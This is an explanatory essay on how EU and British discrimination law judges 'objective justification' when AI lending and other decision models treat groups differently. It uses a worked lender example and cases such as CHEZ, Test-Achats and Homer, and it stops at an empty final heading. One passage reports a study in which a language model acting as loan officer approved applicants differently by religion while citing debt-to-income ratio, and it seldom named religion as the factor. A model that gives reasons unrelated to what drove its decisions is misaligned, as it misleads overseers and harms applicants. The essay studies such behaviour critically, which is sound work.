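# What counts as an objective justification when an AI treats groups differently

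## The question and the terms it needs

An objective justification is a defence against a claim of discrimination. When an organisation's rule leaves one group of people worse off than another, the organisation can argue that the rule serves a legitimate aim by means that are suitable, necessary and in proportion to the harm. Lenders, employers and welfare offices now use AI systems to make many decisions, so they may have to defend rules that nobody wrote down and that their own staff do not fully understand.

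Anyone who builds or judges an objective justification defence has to find out both whether the stated reason would be good enough if it were true and whether it produced the decision. People can easily answer one of these questions and assume they have answered both.

### A lender's model

Take a lender that uses a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B, which differ in ethnic origin.

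| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved | 800 | 600 |
| Approved, and repay | 720 | 540 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 80 | 60 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% |

The lender can point out that nine in ten approved borrowers in each group repay. Someone in group B can reply that the model rejects 400 people from group B and only 200 from group A. Both are right, and we cannot settle the dispute by arithmetic, because several reasonable measures of fairness conflict. The example also assumes that the lender knows whether the people it refused would have repaid, which a real lender never learns.

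A *protected characteristic* is a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. Ethnic origin counts as part of race, so the gap between A and B needs scrutiny. Income is not on the list, and *Law*, an online text for computer scientists based on work by Hilde Weerts and colleagues, notes that European Union legislation leaves it out too. Many people are still troubled when an algorithm treats the poor worse.

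A *disparity* is a measured difference between groups in results or in errors, before anyone has judged whether it is wrong. Here the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. Applicants cannot measure this themselves, because the bank holds the figures. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a customer who applies for a loan on a bank's website and is automatically refused. She cannot see why she was refused or whether the system refuses a disproportionate share of women.

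A *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts. The base rate for repayment is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and the approval rates happen to match these figures exactly. The difference in base rates needs explaining too, even though it appears to explain the disparity in approvals. The recorded rates may be wrong if, for example, the lender's staff used to phone late payers in group A but report late payers in group B as defaulters. Or the rates may be correct and still reflect lower wages and less family wealth in group B. A base rate also doesn't describe any one applicant. The model refuses 60 of the 600 people in group B who would repay.

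*Direct discrimination* is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Its American counterpart is called disparate treatment. The lender would discriminate directly if it deducted points for membership of group B or set that group a higher pass mark. This would be true even if the deduction matched the base rate exactly, because the lender would still be deducting points for ethnic origin.

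*Indirect discrimination* is applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage without justification. The American counterpart is disparate impact. Suppose the lender scores everyone by one formula that includes the loan default rate among borrowers from the applicant's university. Earnest, an American student lender, used such a variable until September 2017. In an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest denied all the allegations and settled in 2025.

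Objective justification applies mainly to indirect discrimination because the defence is part of the definition. Nobody can say whether a neutral rule discriminates until someone has examined its justification. The law mostly does not allow this defence for direct discrimination. Approval rates of 80% for one group and 60% for another are compatible with either kind, so an investigator has to examine what information the model uses as well as its results for each group.

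### Three things called a reason

When asked why the lender refused a particular woman in group B, people may give three different kinds of answer and call each of them the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes them. An explanatory reason is whatever explains the decision, which for a model's decision means whatever caused it. A motivating reason is a consideration that the decider took to favor the decision and acted on. A normative reason is a fact that actually favors the decision.

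The encyclopedia's example is a Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. This motivates her but is not a reason in favour of the tax, and her motive does not change how much the tax benefits children.

Explanatory and motivating reasons differ when the decider is mistaken. An earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she was unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, while his belief in it explains the killing. There was no reason in favour of killing her.

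A single refusal based on Earnest's university variable can involve all three. According to the Attorney General, people at the company chose the early model's variables and weights by hand, and their motivating reason was the hypothesis that these would predict default. If an applicant then fell below the pass mark because she lost points for her university, the lost points caused the refusal. Whether there was a good reason to refuse her is a separate question, which depends on how well a university's default rate predicts whether one of its graduates will default, and on whether that predictive value justifies the burden on Black and Hispanic applicants. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether its chosen variables predicted default.

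With a scoring formula, the motives belong to the people who built and adopted it. This is less clear with a large language model, because it can write out considerations for and against a loan much as a loan officer would. Those sentences have the form of motivating reasons, but it takes testing to find out whether they describe what produced the answer.

A person can also have a good reason and not act on it. The encyclopedia's example is someone who could vacuum early in the morning because there will be no time later, and also because it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may know both reasons and act on only one. Similarly, a lender may have a sensible rule about debt in its manual and still refuse people for other reasons.

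### What "objective" means

In discrimination law, an objective reason must be independent of the protected characteristic and supported by evidence. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. "People in group B are bad borrowers" fails because it is a claim about the characteristic. "Applicants who changed jobs last year are a risk" is independent of ethnic origin, and it could count as objective if good repayment data supported it, but not if its only basis were a manager's hunch.

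Deciding whether a justification is objective still requires value judgment. The European Court of Human Rights, as Zuiderveen Borgesius reports, finds no "objective and reasonable justification" where a measure lacks a legitimate aim, or where the means are out of reasonable proportion to the aim. "Legitimate" and "reasonable" are not quantities. According to *Law*, judges decide case by case how significant the harm is and whether the aim is legitimate, and European statutes contain no fairness metric with a threshold. Suppose that dropping the university variable would lead to ten more defaults a year and let thirty more creditworthy people in group B borrow. The lender can establish both numbers from data, but somebody still has to decide whether the additional loans are worth the additional defaults.

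### Defensible and faithful justifications

A justification is *defensible* when its stated reason would, if true, satisfy the legal and moral test. It is *faithful* when it names the factors that actually changed the decision. Computer scientists use "faithful" in nearly the same way. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents a model's behaviour for a particular input. A justification can have either property without the other, because defensibility concerns normative reasons and faithfulness concerns causes.

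| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensible** | The lender cites high debts. With lower debts, the same applicant would have got the loan. | The lender cites high debts. Removing a line about the applicant's religion would have reversed the refusal, and the lender does not mention it. |
| **Not defensible** | The lender admits that it deducts points for being a man. Without the deduction, the applicant would have passed. | A clerk tells an applicant that the lender refuses unmarried women, a rule it dropped years ago. The model refused her over an unpaid loan. |

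Only the justification in the top left cell supports the decision it is given for. The clerk's answer is the most unusual of the four, because people seldom invent a bad reason, but it shows that a sound decision can have a bad justification.

The top right cell is the most worrying, and *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely matches it. Several language models acted as loan officers and assessed 2,500 synthetic applications, each in versions that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. This is a *counterfactual test*: change one feature of a case, keep the rest, and see whether the decision and the stated reason change. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it rejected one version, citing the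 debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same ratio. When changing the religion flipped the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

Debt relative to income cannot explain why two applications with the same ratio came out differently, though it is about as respectable a reason as a lender can give. It may have played some part in the decisions, since an applicant with light debts might have passed in both versions. Arcuschin and colleagues treat such a result as a candidate for audit, not a finding of discrimination, because an unmentioned factor may still be legitimate.

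A *post-hoc rationalization* is a reason that someone gives after a decision but that did not cause it. People can produce one without intending to. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest's employees had to pick their reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu, which at various times lacked educational variables that the models used, and that they chose another reason when the real one was missing. The Office also alleged that when the software failed to generate a specific reason for a model's refusal, an employee had to work out why the model had refused without seeing how it had reached its result. The reasons given in either case could sound ordinary.

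Readers are poor judges of whether an explanation is faithful or merely persuasive. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found a language model's explanations persuasive even when its prediction was wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies. One proxy tests whether the cited factors are enough on their own to sustain the prediction, and another tests whether the prediction weakens without them. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two proxies can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

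A case from Finland shows that the true reason for a decision can be unlawful. A credit company, Svea Ekonomi, refused a man credit for an online purchase because of a statistical score that used gender, age, native language and place of residence. The company had not looked at his own finances. He would have met its criteria had he been a woman or a Swedish speaker, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal held that this was direct discrimination on several grounds and ordered a conditional fine of 100,000 euros, as Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* records. A faithful explanation of the score would have described that discrimination. A later review by the country's financial regulator, reported in FIN-FSA's *Supervision release 8 April 2026*, found that some lenders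 had not checked the criteria in their scoring models against discrimination law.

American lending rules explicitly separate the two properties. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose such a factor, for example the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. This is a duty to be faithful, and a lender could fully meet it by telling a woman that it had lowered her score because of her sex.

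## First step: is a justification allowed at all?

The law does not allow any justification for some kinds of discrimination, so a lender with flawless repayment data could still have no defence. The first step is to work out which kind of discrimination the model might involve, before gathering evidence for a justification.

For direct discrimination, European Union and British law generally allow only listed exceptions, such as a job that must go to a person of one sex. The main departure from this rule is age, which in Britain is the only characteristic for which the *Equality Act 2010* lets an organisation defend direct discrimination as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. By contrast, the court that applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds states, asks for an objective and reasonable justification whether the discrimination is direct or indirect.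 A welfare office might therefore answer a Convention claim with an argument that would fail against an Equality Act claim about the same model.

Whether a case is labelled direct or indirect discrimination can come close to deciding it. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) discusses the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's view that an accurate algorithm will usually pass the test for indirect discrimination, because human decision-makers will seldom predict as well. If he is right, most lenders with an accurate model will win if the case is labelled indirect discrimination and lose if it is labelled direct. Kelly-Lyth thinks courts should demand more than accuracy.

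The law must also protect the trait in the sector concerned. As Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, the EU's equality directives cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work, but only sex and racial or ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services. The directives therefore don't cover a bank that marks down loan applicants for their religion, though some national laws, including Britain's, do.

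### Sound statistics, no defence

Insurers used to charge men and women different prices, and they had good statistical grounds. A 2004 EU directive banned the practice for new contracts, but Article 5(2) let member states permit proportionate differences where sex was a determining factor in the risk, based on "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data". Belgium used this exemption for life assurance. A consumer organisation, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged the Belgian law.

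Every government and EU institution that took part in the case defended the exemption. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, the advisory opinion that preceded the judgment, Kokott (2010) found the European Commission's position astonishing. The Commission had called such price differences incompatible with equal treatment in its original proposal for the directive, and it could not plausibly explain why it had changed its mind.

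In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012. It reasoned fairly narrowly that the directive assumed men and women are in comparable situations for insurance, and that an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's purpose. The Court did not find that the statistics were wrong, and it struck down the exemption even though accurate data had been a condition from the start.

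A lender that deducts points for ethnic origin is in a similar position, because the court will not consider proof that the deduction improves the lender's predictions.

### A neutral rule with an ethnic reason

A rule can count as direct discrimination even if it does not mention a protected characteristic. In 1999 and 2000 a Bulgarian electricity company, CHEZ, put the meters in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, while it put those in other districts at 1.70 metres. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, could not read her meter to check bills that she thought were too high. The company said it placed the meters there to prevent tampering and unlawful connections.

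The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015) that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the district's inhabitants. Nikolova could still claim discrimination even though she was not Roma herself and other non-Roma people lived there.

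The Court left the Bulgarian court to decide the facts but pointed to evidence that could support a presumption of discrimination. CHEZ had raised the meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma. In other cases it had asserted that Roma people did most of the tampering. When the Bulgarian court asked for proof of tampering, the company called it common knowledge and supplied none. It had also raised every meter in those districts, including those nobody had tampered with. If the Bulgarian court found that these facts created a presumption, CHEZ would have to prove that its reasons were exclusively objective and had nothing to do with ethnicity. According to the Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to lower the meters to an acceptable height before the national court gave judgment, so it never had to prove this.

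A lender that refuses applicants from a postcode because its managers distrust the ethnic group living there would be in much the same position as CHEZ. The outcome is less clear when nobody distrusted the group and a learning algorithm found that the postcode predicts default.

### Four model designs

A *proxy* is a piece of information that stands in for a protected characteristic. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) say an investigator has to establish both proxy capacity, which is how far the information reveals the characteristic, and proxy use, which is whether the model relies on the information in a way that leaves someone worse off. They argue that direct discrimination requires an "inextricable" link between the proxy and the characteristic, and that the proxy must significantly influence the result, though it need not be the main cause.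 A characteristic that is merely in the background is not enough. In one British case, a woman lost her job after her relationship with her manager ended, and argued that this would not have happened to a man. The tribunal held that she was dismissed because the relationship had broken down.

Suppose first that the lender's model has an input field for ethnic origin. If the field lowers an applicant's score, EU and British courts will very probably call this direct discrimination, whatever the lender intended. American disparate treatment is narrower. Kelly-Lyth (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination*, says it requires intention or an explicit classification, and an ethnic origin field would be an explicit classification. The Dutch tax administration used a fraud-risk model for childcare benefits that took Dutch nationality as an explicit factor, yet according to Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues,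 the Dutch data protection authority analysed it as indirect discrimination. The authority reasoned that the administration could have used a less harmful factor that combined nationality with residence status.

Deleting the field for a protected characteristic does not prevent direct discrimination if a perfect proxy remains, as *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) stresses for British law. In the standard British case, *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 62 therefore had to pay when a woman of the same age got in free. British judges ask whether there is an exact correspondence between the people the criterion disadvantages and the protected group. Only men were disadvantaged at the pool, so the discrimination was direct, even though most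 men were not between 60 and 64. Similarly, the EU court treated a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination in *Dekker*.

Perfect proxies can be hard to detect in data. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues examined a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 American census and measured how much each variable revealed about sex, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). One variable, a person's relationship to the householder, includes the values "husband" and "wife", which almost always reveal a person's sex. An auditor who checked only the variable's overall score would miss this, because that score was only 0.271.

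Two harmless inputs can also combine into a perfect proxy. In an example from the same article, a school once took only boys and later admitted girls. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age reveals much about an applicant's sex, but everyone who meets both conditions is a man. A machine-learning model can find such combinations without its developers noticing. It remains unclear how complicated a combination the courts will accept as a proxy.

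Most real inputs are partial proxies, such as a postcode or the university variable that Earnest used. Courts usually treat these as indirect discrimination, which the lender can try to justify. Some inputs are too weakly linked to a protected trait to count even as indirect discrimination. In *Jyske Finans*, a credit company ran an extra identity check on customers born outside the EU. The EU court held that a country of birth does not by itself establish someone's ethnic origin, and it found neither direct nor indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin.

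British and EU law seem to differ when the overlap is large but incomplete. Under the British test, one disadvantaged person from outside the group should be enough to make the discrimination indirect. In *WABE*, a case about employers' dress codes, the EU court held that a ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban limited to large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. The overlap was not exact, since people also wear large political badges. The court has never said whether an overlap of 80% or 90% would be enough for direct discrimination.

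Another approach is to ask why the proxy predicts anything. After Test-Achats, a car insurer might drop sex from its model and find that the model gives more weight to part-time work. If women make fewer claims and more often work part-time, part-time work predicts claims partly because it correlates with sex. The American scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases like this, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues report, but still treat them as a kind of disparate impact. European courts would probably also call the insurer's discrimination indirect, since many men work part-time.

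Finally, suppose a language model reads the whole application as text. It can infer the applicant's sex or ethnic origin from a name, a college or a hobby, even if nobody has told it either. In some cases the text contains a perfect proxy. Amazon developed a recruitment tool that marked down graduates of all-women's colleges, though the company says it never used the tool. Kelly-Lyth argues that scoring a girls' school below a boys' school is direct discrimination, because only women attended the girls' school.

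A surname is a looser clue, so after *Jyske Finans* the claim of an inextricable link to ethnic origin looks weak. The applicant has a better argument if she compares the model to a human loan officer. An officer who marks down foreign-sounding names discriminates directly in British law, even without realising it. If changing only the name changes the model's answer, she can argue that the model does the same. The lender probably could not reply that the model had guessed her origin wrongly, given that Nikolova was not Roma. But Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues concede that judges have handled unconscious bias intuitively and have left no clear test that carries over to a machine. The religion experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues is easier to classify because the application stated the applicant's religion, which makes religion an explicit input even though it was written as a sentence.

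### The claim that many algorithms discriminate directly

Until recently, most scholars assumed that algorithms discriminate only indirectly unless someone gives them a protected characteristic as an input or intends harm. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) calls this narrow focus "both normatively undesirable and legally flawed". It builds on a UK Supreme Court judgment that recognised two routes to direct discrimination. A criterion can be inherently discriminatory, as in the swimming pool case, or the protected characteristic can influence the decision-maker, consciously or not.

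The second route is the more ambitious half of their argument. They say that when a model learns to prefer one group's traits because biased people chose its training examples, it automates those people's bias, and the law should treat the automated bias like the original. A British medical school's experience shows why this view is attractive. In the 1980s, as Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts, the school built a program to sort applicants and trained it on the school's past admissions. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the human selectors had done so. Those selectors would have had no general defence under today's law, and it would be strange if the school gained one by training a program on their decisions.

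One reply is that it is hard to tell whether a model has copied a bias or found a real pattern. Kelly-Lyth gives the example of a model that rewards slow speech and active verbs because they correlate with strong sales. If clients buy more from men, and men more often talk that way, the model may be using these traits as a proxy for sex. Or the traits may themselves help to sell things. An investigator can inspect a model's training data but not a manager's upbringing. Even so, the data may not show which explanation is right.

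A second reply draws on the definition of direct discrimination. Campbell and Smith (2022) argue in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* that it occurs when someone treats a person adversely and regards that person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. On this account, a scoring formula could hardly discriminate directly by itself, because it does not regard anything as a reason, but the people who adopted it could. A language model that writes out considerations for and against a loan would be a borderline case.

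The third concerns consequences. Kelly-Lyth describes an employer who worries that its managers are biased and replaces their assessments with a tool that still scores women lower, but by less than the managers did. If this counts as indirect discrimination, the employer can argue that the tool was the least biased option available. But if it counts as direct discrimination, the improvement is generally no defence, and the employer may be tempted to go back to the managers, whose bias is harder to prove.

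Decided cases support Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth on perfect proxies. Their argument about learned bias is plausible but rests on an analogy. The argument is weaker still for a system that merely works badly for one group, such as face recognition trained on too few pictures of Black women. Kelly-Lyth calls it artificial to deny that such women lose out because of race and sex, but accepts that current interpretations do not seem to cover them. In 2022, a Dutch student complained that exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treated the case as presumptive indirect discrimination.

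Whoever is right, an organisation that cannot explain its model is at risk if it faces a direct discrimination claim. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, points out that the defence to such a claim is to show that the protected characteristic was not the reason for the decision, which is very difficult for someone who does not know how the algorithm works.

### When treating groups alike is the mistake

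Designing a model to ignore every difference between groups can also be unlawful. The EU court held in *Kalliri* that applying the same minimum height of 1.70 metres to male and female police recruits disadvantaged far more women than men. Employers must also make reasonable accommodations for disabled people, which means treating them differently from other staff.

In medicine, treating everyone identically can produce wrong answers. The World Health Organization's usual threshold for anaemia is 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood for men and 120 for women who are not pregnant. A model that applied 130 to everyone would diagnose anaemia in many healthy women, and one that applied 120 would miss some anaemic men. It is hard to call this use of sex direct discrimination, because the legal definition compares people in a comparable situation, and a man and a woman who both measure 125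 are not in a comparable situation. By contrast, the insurers lost in Test-Achats because the directive treated their male and female customers as comparable.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether language models can tell these situations apart. They define difference awareness as the ability to treat groups differently where the context calls for it. One of their examples is the American military draft, which applies only to men, so a model that gives both sexes the same answer gets the law wrong. Another is that calling Muslims terrorists may do more harm than calling girls terrorists. The researchers wrote about 16,000 questions across eight scenarios, some about facts and others about values. Some questions called for a distinction between groups and others for equal treatment, so a model could not do well by always or never making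 a distinction.

The researchers tested ten models. Some that did very well on older fairness tests did much worse on this one, and common methods of reducing bias could backfire by discouraging models from making distinctions that the questions required. The models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the older tests are still flawed, because a model can score perfectly on many of them by never distinguishing between groups. The value questions need more caution than the factual ones, because the "correct" answer about which insult does more harm depends on the researchers' judgment, while anyone can look up who is liable for the draft.

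### Questions for classifying a system

These questions apply to EU and British law. Their order matters because the answer to an early question can rule out a defence that a later answer would allow.

1. Does the law protect this trait in this sector? If not, discrimination law may not apply, however unfair the result looks.
2. Are the people being compared in a comparable situation? If a medical or legal difference separates them, identical treatment may be the error.
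3. Does the model receive the characteristic, whether as a field or in free text, and does it significantly worsen anyone's result? If so, the discrimination is probably direct.
4. Does any single value of an input, or any combination of inputs, pick out only members of one group? If the model relies on it to their disadvantage, the discrimination is again probably direct.
5. Did anyone choose or keep a neutral criterion because of the group it affects? Under CHEZ this is direct discrimination even if the criterion also catches other people.
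6. Does the result change when only a clue such as a name changes, or did the model learn from biased human decisions? Lawyers disagree about these cases, so the organisation should prepare for both labels.
7. If the discrimination is or may be direct, does a listed exception apply, or is the characteristic age? If neither, accuracy will not rescue the model from a finding of direct discrimination.
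8. If the discrimination is not direct, does the model put one group at a particular disadvantage? If it does, the organisation has to show an objective justification.

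## The European and British test, step by step

The test for an objective justification has four stages: legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance. Lawyers call the last three the proportionality test. A rule that fails at any stage is unlawful.

### Where the test comes from

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the core of the test in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (case C-170/84, 1986). A German department store excluded most part-time workers from its pension scheme, and far more women than men worked part-time. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse shifts on late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court told the German judges to decide whether the rule met a real business need and whether it was appropriate and necessary for meeting that need. The EU's equality directives later put this test into legislation, which requires a legitimate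 aim and means that are "appropriate and necessary".

Section 19 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lets an organisation keep a rule that disadvantages a group if it can show that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". British judges decide whether a rule is proportionate by asking the questions from *Bilka-Kaufhaus*.

The leading British case is *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012). A police force began to require a law degree for the top pay grade of its legal advisers. Homer, who was in his early sixties, could not have finished a part-time degree before he retired. The UK Supreme Court held that the employment tribunal was wrong to treat "appropriate", "necessary" and "proportionate" as interchangeable, because a rule can be appropriate and still go further than necessary. The Court also required tribunals to compare the rule's impact on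 the affected group with the importance of the aim to the employer, which is the balance stage. It sent the case back to the tribunal to apply the test properly.

### Who has to prove what

Under the EU directives, the person who complains must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The organisation must then prove that there was none. Section 136 of the Equality Act works in much the same way. An organisation cannot defend itself against a claim of indirect discrimination by showing that it meant no harm.

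Statistics are the obvious evidence for a presumption of discrimination, but Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, points out that consumers would find them difficult to obtain. An older case, *Danfoss* (1989), helps people who face an opaque system. Workers could not tell how a Danish company set individual pay, and men earned almost 7% more on average. The EU court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, showing that women earn less on average across a fairly large number of workers is enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. A lawyer could use the same argument about a model whose owner will not explain it, although *Danfoss* was only about pay.

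In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants passed a promotion test much less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The Court of Appeal had required the claimants to explain the difference. The UK Supreme Court reversed this, holding that they only had to show that the test disadvantaged their group and that they had suffered the same disadvantage by failing it. A rejected applicant therefore does not need to know how a model works. If someone in group B discovers the gap in the lender's approval rates, she can start to build a case, and the lender has to explain the gap.

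That explanation needs evidence specific to the rule. In *Rinner-Kühn* (1989), German law let employers refuse sick pay to people who worked ten hours a week or less, most of whom were women. The German government argued that such workers were less integrated into the business and less dependent on it. The EU court rejected this as a generalisation about categories of workers. Similarly, a lender could not justify a penalty for frequent changes of address by saying that people who move often are unreliable. It would need repayment data, preferably from its own borrowers.

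### A legitimate aim

Most organisations pass this stage. In *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78*, a report for the European Commission, Tobler (2022) finds that the EU court accepts aims fairly easily and examines the means much more closely. The court has accepted fraud prevention, reducing absence from work, and an employer's wish to look neutral to its customers.

An organisation still has to show a genuine need. In *WABE*, the EU court ruled that a childcare company could not justify a ban on religious signs merely by wanting to be neutral. The company needed evidence, such as parents' wishes or the harm its business would suffer without the ban. In the Bulgarian electricity meter case, preventing theft was a legitimate aim, but the company had to show how much tampering there had been and that there was a current, major risk of more in that district.

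Saving money is the most disputed aim. According to Tobler, purely budgetary considerations can never justify discrimination, even in an acute economic crisis. The leading cases concern governments and public bodies, and it is less clear whether a company may rely on profit. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an online bookshop that sets prices by location to increase profit. As a result, people in mainly Roma streets pay 20% more. Making a profit is lawful, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. But the EU court has never explicitly accepted profit as a legitimate aim, and the aims it has accepted are more specific.

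In *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely by a wish to save money, but that a real need to live within its means can be a legitimate aim. A tribunal has to decide which of these applies, even though the same budget cut could be described either way.

Our lender would do best to say that it aims to lend to people who will repay. This aim is specific, and it protects borrowers from debts they cannot manage and the lender from losses. Giving increased profit as the aim would invite an unnecessary argument.

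### Suitability

A rule is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim. Some rules fail because they apply to the wrong people. Seda Kücükdeveci joined a German company at 18 and lost her job at 28. German law ignored work done before the age of 25 when it set her notice period, so her ten years of service counted as three. The stated aim was to make it easier to dismiss young workers, who could supposedly find new jobs more easily. But the rule applied to everyone who joined a company before turning 25, even if they were middle-aged when they were dismissed. The EU court therefore held that the rule was not appropriate to its aim. The case concerned direct age discrimination, but the suitability test uses the same words for indirect discrimination.

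The organisation must also pursue its aim consistently. The employer in *WABE*, which had told a Muslim employee to remove her headscarf, had a stronger case because it had also told another employee to remove a Christian cross. A lender would have trouble defending a strict pass mark if its managers regularly waived it for friends of existing customers.

Accuracy is good evidence of suitability. Of the 2,000 applicants in our example, 1,400 would repay. If the lender chose 1,400 borrowers at random, about 420 would default. The model also approves 1,400 people, but only 140 of them default. The lender has shown that the model helps it lend to people who will repay.

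A claimant can attack this evidence in two ways. She can question the records, because if staff treated late payers differently in each group, the model may be accurate only about how the staff behaved. She can also challenge part of the model. In British law, the claimant identifies the "provision, criterion or practice" that disadvantages her, so she could choose the university variable instead of the whole model. The lender would then have to show that this variable helps to predict default, and not just that the model is accurate, because an accurate model can contain variables that contribute almost nothing.

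### Necessity

A rule is necessary if no other rule with a smaller disparity, or with no disparity, would achieve the aim. In *Achbita*, a Belgian company dismissed a receptionist who insisted on wearing an Islamic headscarf at work. The EU court held that the company should have considered whether it could offer her a post without visual contact with customers, provided that doing so placed no additional burden on the company. Competitors' practices can also be evidence. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that a shop would find it harder to call its pricing method necessary if its rivals managed without one.

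The two systems word the test slightly differently. The EU court has required that a measure go no further than is "strictly necessary", at least in cases about religious dress. British courts require that it be "reasonably necessary", so an employer does not have to prove that every alternative was impossible.

Suppose the lender tests a version of its model without the university variable. As in the earlier example, ten more borrowers would default and thirty more creditworthy people in group B would get loans. For the table, suppose also that all forty additional borrowers belong to group B, and that the lender earns £500 from each repaid loan and loses £2,000 on each default.

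| | Current model | Without the university variable |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 800 | 800 |
| Approved in group B | 600 | 640 |
| Gap in approval rates | 20 points | 16 points |
| Borrowers who repay | 1,260 | 1,290 |
| Borrowers who default | 140 | 150 |
| Share of borrowers who repay | 90% | 89.6% |
| Lender's annual return | £350,000 | £345,000 |

The lender's original evidence compared the model with choosing borrowers at random, but necessity requires a comparison with other models. If the second model had produced the same return, the university variable would clearly have been unnecessary. Because the second model reduces the lender's return by £5,000 a year, or 1.4%, a court would have to decide whether it still achieves the aim. The lender won't know that such a model exists unless it has looked for one.

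### Balance

A necessary rule is still unjustified if it does too much harm. The EU court said that even if raising the Bulgarian electricity meters were the only effective way to prevent theft, it would be unjustified if it excessively harmed the residents' interest in reading their own meters and in receiving electricity without being stigmatised.

The EU directives mention only "appropriate and necessary", and Tobler observes that in most cases the EU court does not discuss balance separately. In Britain, *Homer* makes balance part of the test. This could matter a great deal to a lender with an accurate model, because a court that considers balance can accept that the model is the best predictor available and still reject it.

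In our example, the court would weigh £5,000 a year against thirty creditworthy people who cannot borrow because of a variable that disadvantages their ethnic group. It should also consider the ten extra people who would default, since a default can damage their credit records and leave them in debt for years. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, unequal prices are harder to justify when the difference is large, the product is a necessity rather than a luxury, or the company has a monopoly or near-monopoly. These circumstances matter for loans too, so refusing thirty mortgages in a town with one lender would weigh more than refusing thirty holiday loans.

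### Why the court decides for itself

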